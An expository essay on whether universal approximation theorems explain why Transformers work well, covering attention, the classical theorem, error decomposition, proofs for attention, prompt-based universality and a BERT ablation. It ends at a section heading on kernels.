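# Does universal approximation explain why Transformers work so well?

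## Transformers, universal approximation, and the claim that one explains the other

A Transformer is a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Most large language models now use it, and researchers also use it to process images and predict protein structures. Like other neural networks, a Transformer is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the formula's outputs fit a large collection of examples.

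A universal approximation theorem is a mathematical result that a family of such formulas can approximate any continuous function (roughly, one whose output does not jump when its input changes slightly) as closely as desired, provided the formulas may be large enough. Mathematicians proved the first theorems of this type for simple neural networks in 1989, and thirty years later Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved one for Transformers. Some authors have proposed that this property partly explains why Transformers work so well. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a Transformer computes and exactly what the theorem guarantees.

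### The parts of a Transformer

Text enters a Transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, so a passage of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ vectors. Each layer turns these into $n$ new vectors of the same length. In a language model, a final step converts the last vector into a probability for each possible next token.

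Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three weight matrices and so obtains three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how large a share the other token will have in the result, and the value is what it contributes. Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, set out the calculation. For a passage whose tokens attend to one another it reads

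$$a_{ij} = \frac{(W^Q x_i)\cdot(W^K x_j)}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}},\qquad x_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W^V x_j .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

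In a passage of three tokens with $d = 4$, suppose one token has the query (1, 1, 0, 0) and the three keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0). The query's dot products with the keys are 2, 0 and 4, and dividing by $\sqrt 4 = 2$ gives scores of 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.00 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the shares are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. If the values are (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0), the token's new vector is (3.64, 3.02, 0, 0), and most of it comes from the last token. Replacing the last token with one whose score is 0 changes the shares to 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The weight matrices stay the same, but the proportions in which the layer mixes the values change with the input.

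A Transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each doing this calculation with its own matrices. It then concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which handles each token's vector separately and uses the same weights for all of them:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Residual connections around both parts add each part's input to its output, so each part computes a correction to the vector.

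Attention as described so far ignores word order. Shuffling the input vectors shuffles the output vectors in the same way and changes nothing else, a property that Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) call permutation equivariance in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*. The word "dog" would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Positional encoding fixes this by giving the model information about each token's position, for example by adding a vector that depends only on the position to the token's own vector.

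### What the classical theorem guarantees

The feed-forward layer above is itself a small neural network with one hidden layer, the kind that the theorems of 1989 were about. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) credits the first version of the universal approximation theorem to three independent proofs from that year, by George Cybenko, by Ken-Ichi Funahashi, and by Kurt Hornik and colleagues. These proofs covered S-shaped activation functions. Hornik extended the result to a wider class in 1991, and in 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues found the exact condition a continuous activation function must meet for the theorem to hold.

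In full, the theorem is this. Let $\sigma$ be continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs, for every continuous function $f$ on $K$, and for every error $\varepsilon > 0$, there exist a number $m$ of hidden units and weights $a_j, w_j, b_j$ such that

$$\Bigl|\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j)\Bigr| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K .$$

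The example $\sigma(x) = x^2$, from *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), shows why polynomial activations are excluded. Any sum of such units is a quadratic, however many units there are, and most functions are not close to any quadratic.

The definition fixes the function and the error first, and the network can then be chosen to suit them. That one network must meet the error bound for every input in $K$, which is why "for every $x$" comes last. If the network came first, a single network would have to approximate every function, which is impossible because a network with fixed weights computes exactly one function. The universal approximation property, or universality for short, therefore belongs to a family of models, not to a single finite model. The family of all Transformers, of every size and with every setting of their weights, can be universal,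 but GPT-3 with its trained weights is not.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses a small construction to show how network size depends on the permitted error. For a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 5, and a permitted error of 0.1, the construction divides the interval into pieces of length 0.02. On each piece, the network outputs the function's value at the left end. One hidden unit per breakpoint is enough, because each unit only has to switch on when the input passes its breakpoint and add the change in height. The construction therefore uses about fifty units, or about a hundred if the permitted error is halved.

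An intermediate reading fixes the network's size in advance and lets only the weights vary with the function and the allowed error. This reading can hold with two hidden layers, although many textbooks assume that it is false. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) shows that $3d + 2$ units in two hidden layers (eight units for two inputs) can approximate every continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy, if the activation function is specially built. With one hidden layer and two or more inputs, the paper shows that the reading is false. For any continuous activation function, a fixed number of units cannot approximate some continuous functions to arbitrary accuracy.

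The trick is easiest to see with a single input and a single unit. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be put in a list, and they come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on an interval. Joining their graphs smoothly, end to end along the number line, gives a curve that can serve as the activation function. To approximate a given function, we shift the curve until the right polynomial lies over the interval. This one-unit family is universal with only one adjustable number, the shift. It is useless in practice because approximating a function now means finding a shift that may be astronomically large, with no reason to expect that nearby shifts give similar functions. Ordinary activation functions such as ReLU do not allow this construction. A ReLU network with one input and $m$ hidden units has at most $m$ bends, so it cannot closely approximate a zigzag with enough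 teeth, and the family is universal only if $m$ can grow.

The definition of universal approximation is the same for Transformers, except that the inputs and outputs are sequences of vectors. The classical theorem does not immediately imply that Transformers satisfy this definition. The feed-forward layer can approximate any continuous function of one token's vector, but it processes each token separately. Only attention combines information from different tokens, so a separate proof is needed to show that it can do this well enough to approximate functions that depend on several tokens jointly.

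### Three sources of error

A trained model can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with the size of its family. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analysed how these sources of error trade off against one another. Let $E$ stand for a model's average loss on new data, where loss is a measure of how bad its predictions are. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $f^*_F$ the best member of the chosen family $F$, $f_n$ the member that best fits the $n$ available training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the model that the training run delivered. In lecture slides, Bottou writes the excess loss as a sum:

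$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best possible loss is 2.00, the best Transformer of a given size would reach 2.05, the one that best fits the training data reaches 2.30, and the actual training run stopped at 2.40. The approximation error is then 0.05, the estimation error 0.25, and the optimization error 0.10. A universality theorem concerns only the approximation error. If the best predictor is a continuous function on a bounded domain, the theorem guarantees that some larger family of Transformers would bring this error as close to zero as desired, but the other 0.35 could stay the same or grow.

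The total error can grow because reducing one term can increase another. When examples are scarce, a larger family offers more ways to fit the training set by accident, which raises the estimation error. Bottou treats this as the small-scale case, where the number of examples is the limiting factor. In the large-scale case, which includes most language models, the limiting factor is computing time, and a larger family leaves time for fewer training steps or examples. In both cases, an engineer with a fixed budget wants the smallest total error, which seldom occurs where the approximation error is zero.

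*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on learning theory, objects that the three errors do not separate so neatly, because the features of real data that make approximation easier also help a model to generalize, that is, to do well on examples outside its training set. That seems right about the causes of the errors. The sum is still an identity that holds for any model, but one change to an architecture can change all three terms. In a large network, many settings of the weights may also fit the training data equally well, so $f_n$ is not one function, and the loss on new data depends on which setting training reaches. The tendency to reach some settings rather than others is the inductive bias of the architecture and its training method. Universality has no bearing on this bias and, if anything, means that the family contains more functions that fit the training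 data but do badly on new data.

### The argument from universality to success

In *Dynamic Universal Approximation Theory*, Wang and Li (2024) ask "What Makes Transformer So Powerful in LLMs?" and answer that Transformers have a stronger form of universal approximation than older networks. They rewrite a stack of attention and feed-forward layers as a sum with the same shape as the one in the classical theorem, except that some coefficients depend on the input, like the shares in the numerical example above. They argue that a classical network can fit only one function once training has fixed its weights, whereas a Transformer can fit a different function for each prompt and can therefore translate, summarize and write code.

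This argument has two problems. First, the sum resembles the classical one, but the classical proof relies on constant coefficients that can be chosen freely, while a Transformer's coefficients are outputs of earlier layers. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that Transformers can approximate every function, which Yun and colleagues had to prove by other means. Second, the contrast between one function and many doesn't hold, because the prompt is part of the input. "Summarize this letter" and "translate this letter" are two inputs to one function, and the classical theorem already covers that function, even if its output changes sharply between two nearly identical inputs. Input-dependent coefficients may well let a model represent such a function with fewer parameters, which would be a real advantage, but both families would still be universal.

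Other authors are more careful. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes approximation results, including universality, as part of a "theoretical backbone" for the success of neural networks in general. Abbasi and Hooshmand attribute the prominence of Transformers to their "perceived universality and scalability", but add that the guarantees often don't cover optimization. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) says before its proof that a deep understanding of why these models work so well is still lacking. Wright and Gonzalez, after comparing several versions of attention, suggest that the steady results of the standard version may be evidence that universality is useful in practice.

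None of these works sets out every step from the theorem to the success. Written so that the conclusion has a chance of following, the argument needs four premises:

1. Transformers are universal approximators.
2. They achieve the approximation at practical sizes and with practical amounts of data.
3. The architectures they displaced cannot do so, or can do so only at greater cost.
4. Training finds the weights that give the approximation.

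*Therefore* universality explains the practical strength of Transformers.

Only the opening premise is a universality theorem. The premise about practical sizes and data concerns how fast the approximation error falls as models grow, and how large the estimation error remains. The premise about training concerns optimization error and whatever inductive bias selects among the solutions that fit. Zhao similarly says that trained networks in general are useful only if the family contains a good predictor, training finds competitive weights, and the result performs well on new data.

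The theorem doesn't make the premise about practical size likely, because a family of models can be universal and still be far too large to build. For example, a lookup table stores an answer for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for passages of exactly 1,000 tokens can represent every function of those passages without error, but it would have about $10^{4699}$ entries. We need other evidence to determine where Transformers fall between the lookup table and a model of practical size.

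### What it would take for universality to explain anything

An argument can have true premises and a true conclusion without explaining why the conclusion is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. People who take the pills regularly do not become pregnant, so his outcome is predictable, but the pills do not explain it because he would not have become pregnant without them.

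The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation around this kind of case. On his account, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. A good explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the shape of a charged wire, unlike its colour, helps to explain the strength of the electric field around it, since a wire of a different shape would have a different field.

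Universality is a mathematical property, but engineers can change whether a network has it by changing the design. Replacing ReLU with $x^2$ in a network with one hidden layer, for example, necessarily destroys universality. The encyclopedia describes a parallel case in the bridges of Königsberg. Whether a walker can cross each bridge exactly once follows mathematically from how the bridges connect, yet a town council could change the answer by building another bridge. Woodward's *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018) keeps the requirement that explanations answer what-if questions, but allows mathematical generalizations to be part of the explanation. An explanation of Transformers' performance can therefore cite universality in principle, but it has to show that they would have performed differently without it. Unlike the link from design to universality, the link from universality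 to performance is not mathematical, so no theorem can establish it.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher of explanation, offers a further test of the four premises. It starts with a set of premises that entails the outcome, then removes or weakens each one as far as possible while the outcome still follows. Whatever remains is what made the difference. (Strevens's own account adds conditions about the underlying physics.) By this test, universality did not make the difference, because "Transformers can approximate every continuous function" can be weakened to "Transformers can approximate the functions that language and the other tasks require" and the outcome still follows. No one measures a Transformer's success on functions that no task calls for, so a family that failed to approximate many other functions could perform exactly as well.

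A defender can reasonably reply that nobody knows in advance which functions the tasks will require, and that Transformers have succeeded on problems as different as translation and protein structure. Universality would explain that breadth, or at least why no task of this kind was ruled out from the start. This reply has some force, but it leaves open why Transformers do so well at the tasks they can represent.

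Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims that need quite different support.

The boldest version of the claim is that universality is enough to make an architecture strong. For this to hold, every universal family would have to perform well under ordinary conditions, so a single weak one refutes it. Polynomials, which Karl Weierstrass proved universal on an interval in 1885, are one weak family, and Ismailov's one-unit networks, also universal on an interval, are another. The networks of the 1989 theorems had the property for 28 years before anyone built a Transformer. The claim is therefore false as stated. Adding the premises about size, data and training rescues it, but those premises then provide the explanation.

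Universality could explain why Transformers outperform other architectures only if those architectures lack it and would close at least part of the gap if they gained it. If a competing architecture is also universal, universality cannot account for the gap. The usual reply is that the competitor needs many more parameters to reach the same error. That may be true, and it could be a very good explanation, but the explanation would then be the approximation rate, the speed at which the best achievable error falls as parameters are added. Supporting it would require comparing architectures at equal size, with the same data and the same amount of computation. Testing universality itself would be harder still, because almost any change that removes it from an architecture also changes how fast the model runs and how easily it trains, so a difference in performance could not be attributed to universality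 alone.

The most modest claim is that universality is a precondition for the Transformer's success. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a work sceptical about AI, accepts that the classical theorem rules out representational capacity as the bottleneck, but notes that the theorem does not show that a network can learn the right function. Zhao similarly calls the result an "expressive baseline". As the encyclopedia notes, mathematical explanations often show why an outcome is possible, while causal ones show why it occurred rather than some alternative. The precondition claim is of the first kind. Strictly speaking, the precondition is the weaker property that passed Strevens's test, the ability to approximate the functions that the tasks require, and universality is one way of having it.

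How much a precondition like universal approximation explains depends on which architectures are being compared. Without activation functions, an ordinary feed-forward network of any depth reduces to one linear map plus a constant, which cannot represent even a curved boundary between two classes. A ReLU network outperforms it mostly because it can represent functions that the linear network cannot. But when a Transformer outperforms another universal architecture, universal approximation cannot explain the difference, because both architectures have it.

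## The universal approximation theorems for attention

In *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved the argument's first premise, that Transformers are universal approximators, even with very thin layers. Their proof shows what each part of the architecture contributes to universality, and attention contributes surprisingly little. Later theorems rely on attention even less.

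### What Yun and colleagues proved

The theorem covers functions that turn $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each into $n$ new vectors of the same size. The length $n$ stays fixed, so passages of 500 and 501 tokens may need two different Transformers.

Each Transformer layer contains a feed-forward layer with four hidden units and two attention heads of size one, so each query, key and value is a single number. These sizes do not depend on $n$ or $d$, and only the number of layers may grow. A wider layer can compute the same function as a narrow one if some of its weights are zero, so the result also holds for Transformers of ordinary width. Yun and colleagues left out layer normalization, a rescaling step in practical Transformers, to simplify the analysis.

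One version of the theorem concerns Transformers without positional encoding. Let $f$ be any continuous, permutation-equivariant function that is zero outside some bounded region. Then for every $p$ with $1 \le p < \infty$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a Transformer $g$ of this form with

$$d_p(f,g) = \Bigl(\int \lVert f(X) - g(X)\rVert_p^p \, dX\Bigr)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon .$$

A Transformer without positional encoding can approximate only permutation-equivariant functions. Adding trainable positional encoding extends the theorem to every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain.

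This guarantee is weaker than the classical one, which limits the error at every input. The integral limits only a kind of average error over all inputs. With $p = 1$, a Transformer that is wrong by 1 on a region of volume 0.001 and exact everywhere else has an error of 0.001. A vocabulary contains finitely many tokens, so the possible passages of $n$ tokens are isolated points in a continuous space. Isolated points have no volume, so the theorem, taken literally, allows any error on every passage of text.

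Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, closed this gap for Hölder continuous functions, whose output is limited in how fast it can change with the input. They bound the error of standard softmax attention at essentially every input. Their construction uses $3^{dn}$ attention heads per layer for $n$ tokens of $d$ numbers each. Two tokens of one number each require nine heads per layer, and ten tokens of ten numbers each require more than $10^{47}$.

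### How the proof works

Yun and colleagues start their proof by replacing the target function with a staircase function. They divide the input space into small cubes of width $\delta$ and make the staircase constant on each cube, much as Zhao's construction does on an interval. If the cubes are small enough, the staircase is close to the target. The Transformer then only has to identify the cube that contains an input and return the value for that cube.

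Feed-forward layers first round every number in the input down to a multiple of $\delta$. Because of the residual connections, a part whose weights are zero leaves its input unchanged, so the proof can use many feed-forward layers in a row, or many attention layers, by setting the weights of the parts in between to zero.

The next step is harder. The word "bank" may need one output in "river bank" and another in "savings bank", but a feed-forward layer handles each token separately and receives the same vector both times. Attention has to make the two vectors different first. Yun and colleagues call a map that does this for all tokens and sequences a contextual mapping. It gives each token a number such that no two tokens in a sequence share a number and no number occurs in two different sequences. (Without positional encoding, two orderings of the same tokens count as one sequence.)

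A plain average of the tokens doesn't achieve this. Suppose each token is a single number and $\delta = 0.25$, so the possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The pairs (0, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.5) have the same average, 0.375.

Yun and colleagues instead use an operation they call a selective shift, which two attention heads can carry out. For this part of the proof, they replace softmax with hardmax, which gives all the attention to the token with the highest score. Each token's key is its value, and its query is its value minus a threshold. A token above the threshold has a positive query, so the largest key gives the highest score and the head returns the largest value in the sequence. A token below the threshold has a negative query, so the head returns the smallest value. The layer then subtracts the output of a second head with a slightly higher threshold. For a token between the two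 thresholds, the difference is the largest value minus the smallest, and for every other token it is zero. The layer multiplies this difference by $1/\delta$ and adds it to the token.

Let "bank" be 0.25, "river" 0.5 and "savings" 0.75. One layer handles each possible value, in increasing order:

| Step | "river bank" | "savings bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | bank 0.25, river 0.5 | bank 0.25, savings 0.75 |
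| Shift "bank" | bank 1.25, river 0.5 | bank 2.25, savings 0.75 |
| Shift the other word | bank 1.25, river 3.5 | bank 2.25, savings 6.75 |
| Add 64 times the largest value to both | bank 225.25, river 227.5 | bank 434.25, savings 438.75 |

In "river bank", the gap between the two values is 0.25 at the start, so "bank" moves up by 4 × 0.25 = 1. The gap is then 0.75, so "river" moves up by 4 × 0.75 = 3. After these shifts, the larger value identifies the pair of words. The last layer uses it to move each pair's values into their own interval, so different pairs never share a value. "Bank" now has the value 225.25 next to "river" and 434.25 next to "savings".

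The rest of the Transformer is a lookup table. It has one feed-forward layer for each number that can occur. That layer detects tokens with the number and replaces them with the required output. In this small example, the four possible values form six pairs of different values, and each pair needs two lookup layers, one per token. That makes twelve lookup layers and five attention layers. With $\delta = 0.01$ and four tokens, there are 101 attention layers and about 15.7 million lookup layers.

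Finally, the proof converts the modified network back into an ordinary Transformer. Softmax approximates hardmax when the scores are very large, and ReLU units can approximate the step-like activation functions in the rounding and lookup layers. The theorem has four hidden units instead of one because of this second replacement.

In the version without positional encoding, the construction outputs zero whenever two tokens in a sequence round to the same vector. Such sequences fill a negligible volume when $\delta$ is small, so they hardly affect the average error, but almost any paragraph of English repeats a word. The proof with positional encoding avoids this problem by adding 0 to every entry of the first token, 1 to every entry of the next, and so on, so that the same word has different values at different positions.

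### An experiment with simpler layers

If attention's role is to compute a contextual mapping, a component that does this with less computation might replace it. Yun and colleagues tested this on the 12-layer, 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a Transformer that Google introduced in 2018. BERT first learns to fill in masked words, here in Wikipedia articles and books, and then trains on a specific task. One task was MNLI, in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

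They replaced all the attention layers with one of three simpler kinds of layer. An average attention layer weights every token equally, a bilinear projection learns a weight for each pair of positions, and a separable convolution learns weights for nearby positions. Unlike in standard attention, these weights don't depend on which tokens are in the input.

| Layer that mixes the tokens | Parameters | Masked words correct | MNLI accuracy |
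|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 88.3 million | 28% | 66% |
| Bilinear projection | 90 million | 59% | 72.3% |
| Separable convolution | 102.5 million | 60% | 73% |
| Standard attention | 110 million | 63% | 78.2% |

Learned but fixed shares recover most of what averaging loses on masked words, though less of what it loses on MNLI. The models differ in size, which may account for part of standard attention's lead. But size can't explain much of the 31-point gap between averaging and the bilinear projection, because those two models differ by fewer than 2 million parameters.

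In another set of runs, Yun and colleagues replaced only the attention layers closest to the input with convolutions, and tested the models on MNLI and on SQuAD, a question-answering task. Replacing one or two layers improved the results, but replacing more made them worse. Yun and colleagues suggest that early attention layers mostly attend broadly over the whole sequence, which a convolution does more efficiently. They also conclude that attention must do something useful beyond computing contextual mappings.

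The experiment alone doesn't fully support that conclusion, since none of the three replacements computes a contextual mapping in the strict sense. The weaker models might have performed worse because they couldn't represent the right function at all. Later theorems make this explanation much less likely, at least for averaging.

### Universality with less attention

Since 2019, researchers have proved universality under a series of tighter restrictions. Each result fixes some part of the model and lets another part grow as the permitted error shrinks:

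| Result | What stays fixed | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' theorem | Heads, head size and feed-forward width | Number of layers |
| Sparse attention | The same, with a few connections per token | Number of layers |
| A single attention layer | One layer with one head | Feed-forward width |
| Plain averaging | One head with equal shares | Feed-forward width and, slowly, number of layers |
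| Attention without feed-forward layers | Two attention layers | Number of heads |
| Prompting with chosen weights | All weights | Prompt length |
| Prompting with random weights | All weights | Prompt length and the size of the prompt's vectors |

In standard attention every token attends to every other, so a passage of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores per head. Sparse attention computes only some of them. Abbasi and Hooshmand list three conditions under which a sparse Transformer remains universal. Every token must attend to itself, the connections must contain a path that visits each token once, and information must be able to travel between any two tokens, over several layers if necessary. For example, each token could attend to itself, its two neighbours and one central token that attends to all the others. This takes about 5,000 scores instead of a million, and information can travel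 between any two tokens through the central one in two layers.

Kajitsuka and Sato showed in 2024 that a single attention layer with one head can compute a contextual mapping. Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets*, point out that the guaranteed distance between the numbers this mapping assigns to different contexts shrinks exponentially as the vocabulary grows. The feed-forward layers must then distinguish numbers that are almost equal, which requires very large weights and very precise arithmetic.

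Jiao and colleagues went further and replaced learned attention with a plain average. This can work if a feed-forward layer recodes the values before the averaging. In the earlier example, (0, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.5) had the same average. If the layer recodes 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 as 1, 3, 9 and 27, the averages of those two pairs become 14 and 6, and no two pairs share an average. The proof uses a version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, by which any function of several variables can be written as a function of a single sum, after a suitable recoding of each variable. Once every token has access to that sum, further feed-forward layers can map it to the output. To keep track of word order, Jiao and colleagues let the feed-forward layers use different constants at different positions, which standard Transformers do not.

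This result changes how we should interpret the BERT experiment. BERT's feed-forward layers use the same constants everywhere, but its positional encodings also allow them to treat positions differently. Abbasi and Hooshmand describe a similar architecture, Sumformer, which is also universal although it combines tokens only by adding up recoded versions of them. The average-attention model has all the parts that such a construction needs, so it belongs to a family that is universal if its layers may grow. Yet it predicted only 28% of the masked words, while standard attention predicted 63%. Universality therefore cannot explain the difference. At BERT's actual size, averaging may still be unable to represent what attention can, but that would be a difference in approximation rate.

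The feed-forward layers turn out to be dispensable as well. Abbasi and Hooshmand report a proof that two layers of softmax attention are universal by themselves, and Lai and Sun explain that it works by making attention imitate ReLU. A simple case shows that this is possible. Let a token with value $x$ attend to itself with score $\beta x$ and to a blank token with score 0 and value 0. The output is

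$$x \cdot \frac{e^{\beta x}}{e^{\beta x} + 1},$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 10$, an input of 0.5 gives 0.497 and an input of −0.5 gives −0.003. Many heads of this kind can do the work of a feed-forward layer, so the classical theorem applies again.

Some common designs destroy universality. Relative positional encodings adjust the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens, instead of adding a vector to each token. Abbasi and Hooshmand cite a proof that Transformers with such encodings cannot approximate certain continuous functions. If a sequence consists of one token repeated, attention averages equal values, so the distances change the attention weights but not the result. Every position therefore has the same output, and the model cannot compute a function as simple as "output the position of each token". A modified architecture restores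 universality.

T5, a successful language model that Google introduced in 2019, uses relative encodings of this kind. Its success supports the earlier conclusion that a model can perform well without being strictly universal. The functions that models with these encodings can't approximate seem to matter little in practice, since real text rarely consists of one token repeated.

### Universality through the prompt

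All the theorems so far choose the weights to suit the target function. People who use a language model leave its weights alone and change the prompt, which raises the question of whether one fixed Transformer can approximate every function if it receives the right prompt. The family of models here is a single set of weights combined with every possible prompt.

Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), gives a construction in which higher accuracy requires only a longer prompt. An earlier proof from 2023 stored all the functions it might need in the weights, so higher accuracy required a deeper model. Petrov's construction is again a lookup table, but the prompt contains the entries. The entries are vectors that can take any value, not words, and each holds a location and an output value. The input attends most strongly to the vectors whose locations are closest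 to it, and the attention head returns a weighted average of their output values. One attention head is enough for continuous functions on the surface of a sphere, in any number of dimensions. For functions of whole sequences, the number of layers grows with the length of the input but not with the accuracy.

Petrov had set out to prove that prompting is limited, and did find that a prompt cannot change the ratios between the shares that an attention head gives to the user's input tokens. In the numerical example of the previous section, the three shares were 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Adding a prompt token with a score of 2 reduces them to 0.147, 0.054 and 0.399, but their ratios stay the same. This limit does not prevent universality, because the construction relies on how the input attends to the prompt, not on how the input tokens attend to one another.

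The weights in Petrov's proof are still specially chosen. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removes this condition too. Hsu and Lai draw all the weights at random, never train them, and prove that, with probability one, a single softmax attention layer can still approximate any function in a broad class. They find each prompt vector by solving a small system of linear equations, which makes the vector's score fall with distance from a chosen point and its value equal the target function's value at that point. Random matrices almost always allow a solution if the vectors have at least two more entries than the input.

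Greater accuracy requires longer prompts and larger vectors. For a function of one variable with a bounded slope, according to Hsu and Lai's bounds, making the prompt 1,000 times longer cuts the average squared error by a factor of about 100, but the prompt's vectors may have to become 100 times larger. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens by giving one layer of an eight-layer Transformer a specially designed activation function. Like Ismailov's one-unit networks, this design moves much of the difficulty into an activation function that no practical model uses.

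Hsu and Lai write that, for approximation, "pretraining is optional". A Transformer with random weights is already universal through its prompt, so universality cannot explain what training adds.

Ordinary prompts also consist of words from a finite vocabulary. Ma, Xu and Cai (2025), in *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, prove that a single-layer Transformer without positional encoding is not universal under this restriction, however long the prompt. Without positional encoding, only the number of times each word occurs matters. When the input is a single number $x$, the output of softmax attention has the form

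$$\frac{\sum_v c_v\, a_v\, e^{w_v x}}{\sum_v c_v\, e^{w_v x}},$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times that word $v$ occurs in the prompt, and $a_v$ and $w_v$ depend on the word and the fixed weights. The denominator is always positive, so the output is zero only where the numerator is. A sum of $V$ different exponentials can be zero at no more than $V - 1$ points, unless it is zero everywhere. With a vocabulary of three words, no prompt can produce a curve that crosses zero five times. With 50,000 words the limit is far higher, so for functions of a single number it is a restriction in principle more than in practice.

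Positional encoding can restore universality. Adding a different vector at each position turns one word into many vectors, so a finite vocabulary no longer means a finite set of vectors. Ma and colleagues build their prompts one position at a time, in order. If some word plus the positional vector is close enough to a vector they need, they use that word. Otherwise, they use a word that contributes nothing. They get the right coefficients by repetition. For example, they get a coefficient of 0.071 from five words that each contribute $\sqrt 2$ and seven that each contribute −1. The positive results require positional vectors that come arbitrarily close to every point of some region, and they cover ReLU and exponential versions of attention but not softmax. The prompts would be extremely long and look nothing like the instructions people write.

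### Lookup in the proofs and in trained models

Lai and Sun's construction shows most clearly how little universal approximation requires of attention. As the permitted error shrinks, the number of attention parameters stays constant while the number of feed-forward parameters grows without limit. Attention only has to give each token enough information to identify the whole sequence, which almost any way of mixing tokens can do, and the feed-forward layers store the corresponding outputs. Abbasi and Hooshmand likewise find that Transformers remain universal approximators under many changes to the architecture, as long as information can still travel between all the tokens.

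The universality theorems don't show that attention is unimportant. They have to cover every continuous function, including functions with no pattern, for which a model can do little better than store the values. The functions that matter in practice have patterns. For instance, to find an earlier occurrence of the current word, attention can compare a query directly with the keys, but a model that only averages has to recover the match from a single blended vector. Attention may need far fewer parameters for such tasks, but the theorems don't establish whether it does.

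There are also good reasons to doubt that trained Transformers work like the ones in the proofs. In a pure lookup table, each entry is independent of the others, so learning the right output for one passage doesn't help with another. Language models write sensible continuations of passages that nobody has written before, which such a table could not do. The numbers that the proof assigns to contexts also don't reflect meaning. A reader couldn't tell from 225.25 and 434.25 that one "bank" is beside water and the other holds money. Yun and colleagues cite visualizations of BERT in which a word's vectors cluster by sense. They also doubt that Transformers of practical depth compute exact contextual mappings.

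In Yun and colleagues' proof, each group of layers also has a separate job, but training need not produce this division. Wang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks*, note that universality doesn't determine how a network with residual connections spreads an approximation over its layers. They prove that the layers can be chosen so that the error never increases from one to the next. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because it measures only the error of the final output. When they trained every layer to approximate the target, feed-forward networks with residual connections fitted all eight of their test surfaces better. On a surface of fading ripples, the mean squared error fell from 0.1431 to 0.0109. The networks could represent the better solution in both cases, so ordinary training had limited the fit.

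Petrov found a similar gap in a small trained Transformer with four layers. The model had not learned a certain counting task, so Petrov tried to teach it using two methods that adjust the same number of parameters. LoRA, which makes small changes to the weights, reached 92% accuracy. Training a prefix, which consists of 12 adjustable vectors at each layer that act like a prompt, reached 0%. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they allow much longer prompts and use weights that are chosen to suit the construction or, in Hsu and Lai's case, left random. But it shows that a trained Transformer can be hard to steer through a prompt of practical length. Petrov leaves open whether training can produce a model that is universal through its prompt, and whether today's large language models have this property.

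## Attention as a kernel method, and the experiment that swapped the kernel

The theorems about whole Transformers hold for so many kinds of attention that they cannot explain why one kind works better than another. Wright and Gonzalez instead studied attention itself as a kernel method, a type of machine learning with its own, older theory of universality. They trained Transformers using four other kernels in place of the standard one, and suggested from the results that universality is useful in practice. Judging that suggestion requires care because a kernel, an attention head and a whole network can each be universal in a different sense.

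### Kernels and feature spaces

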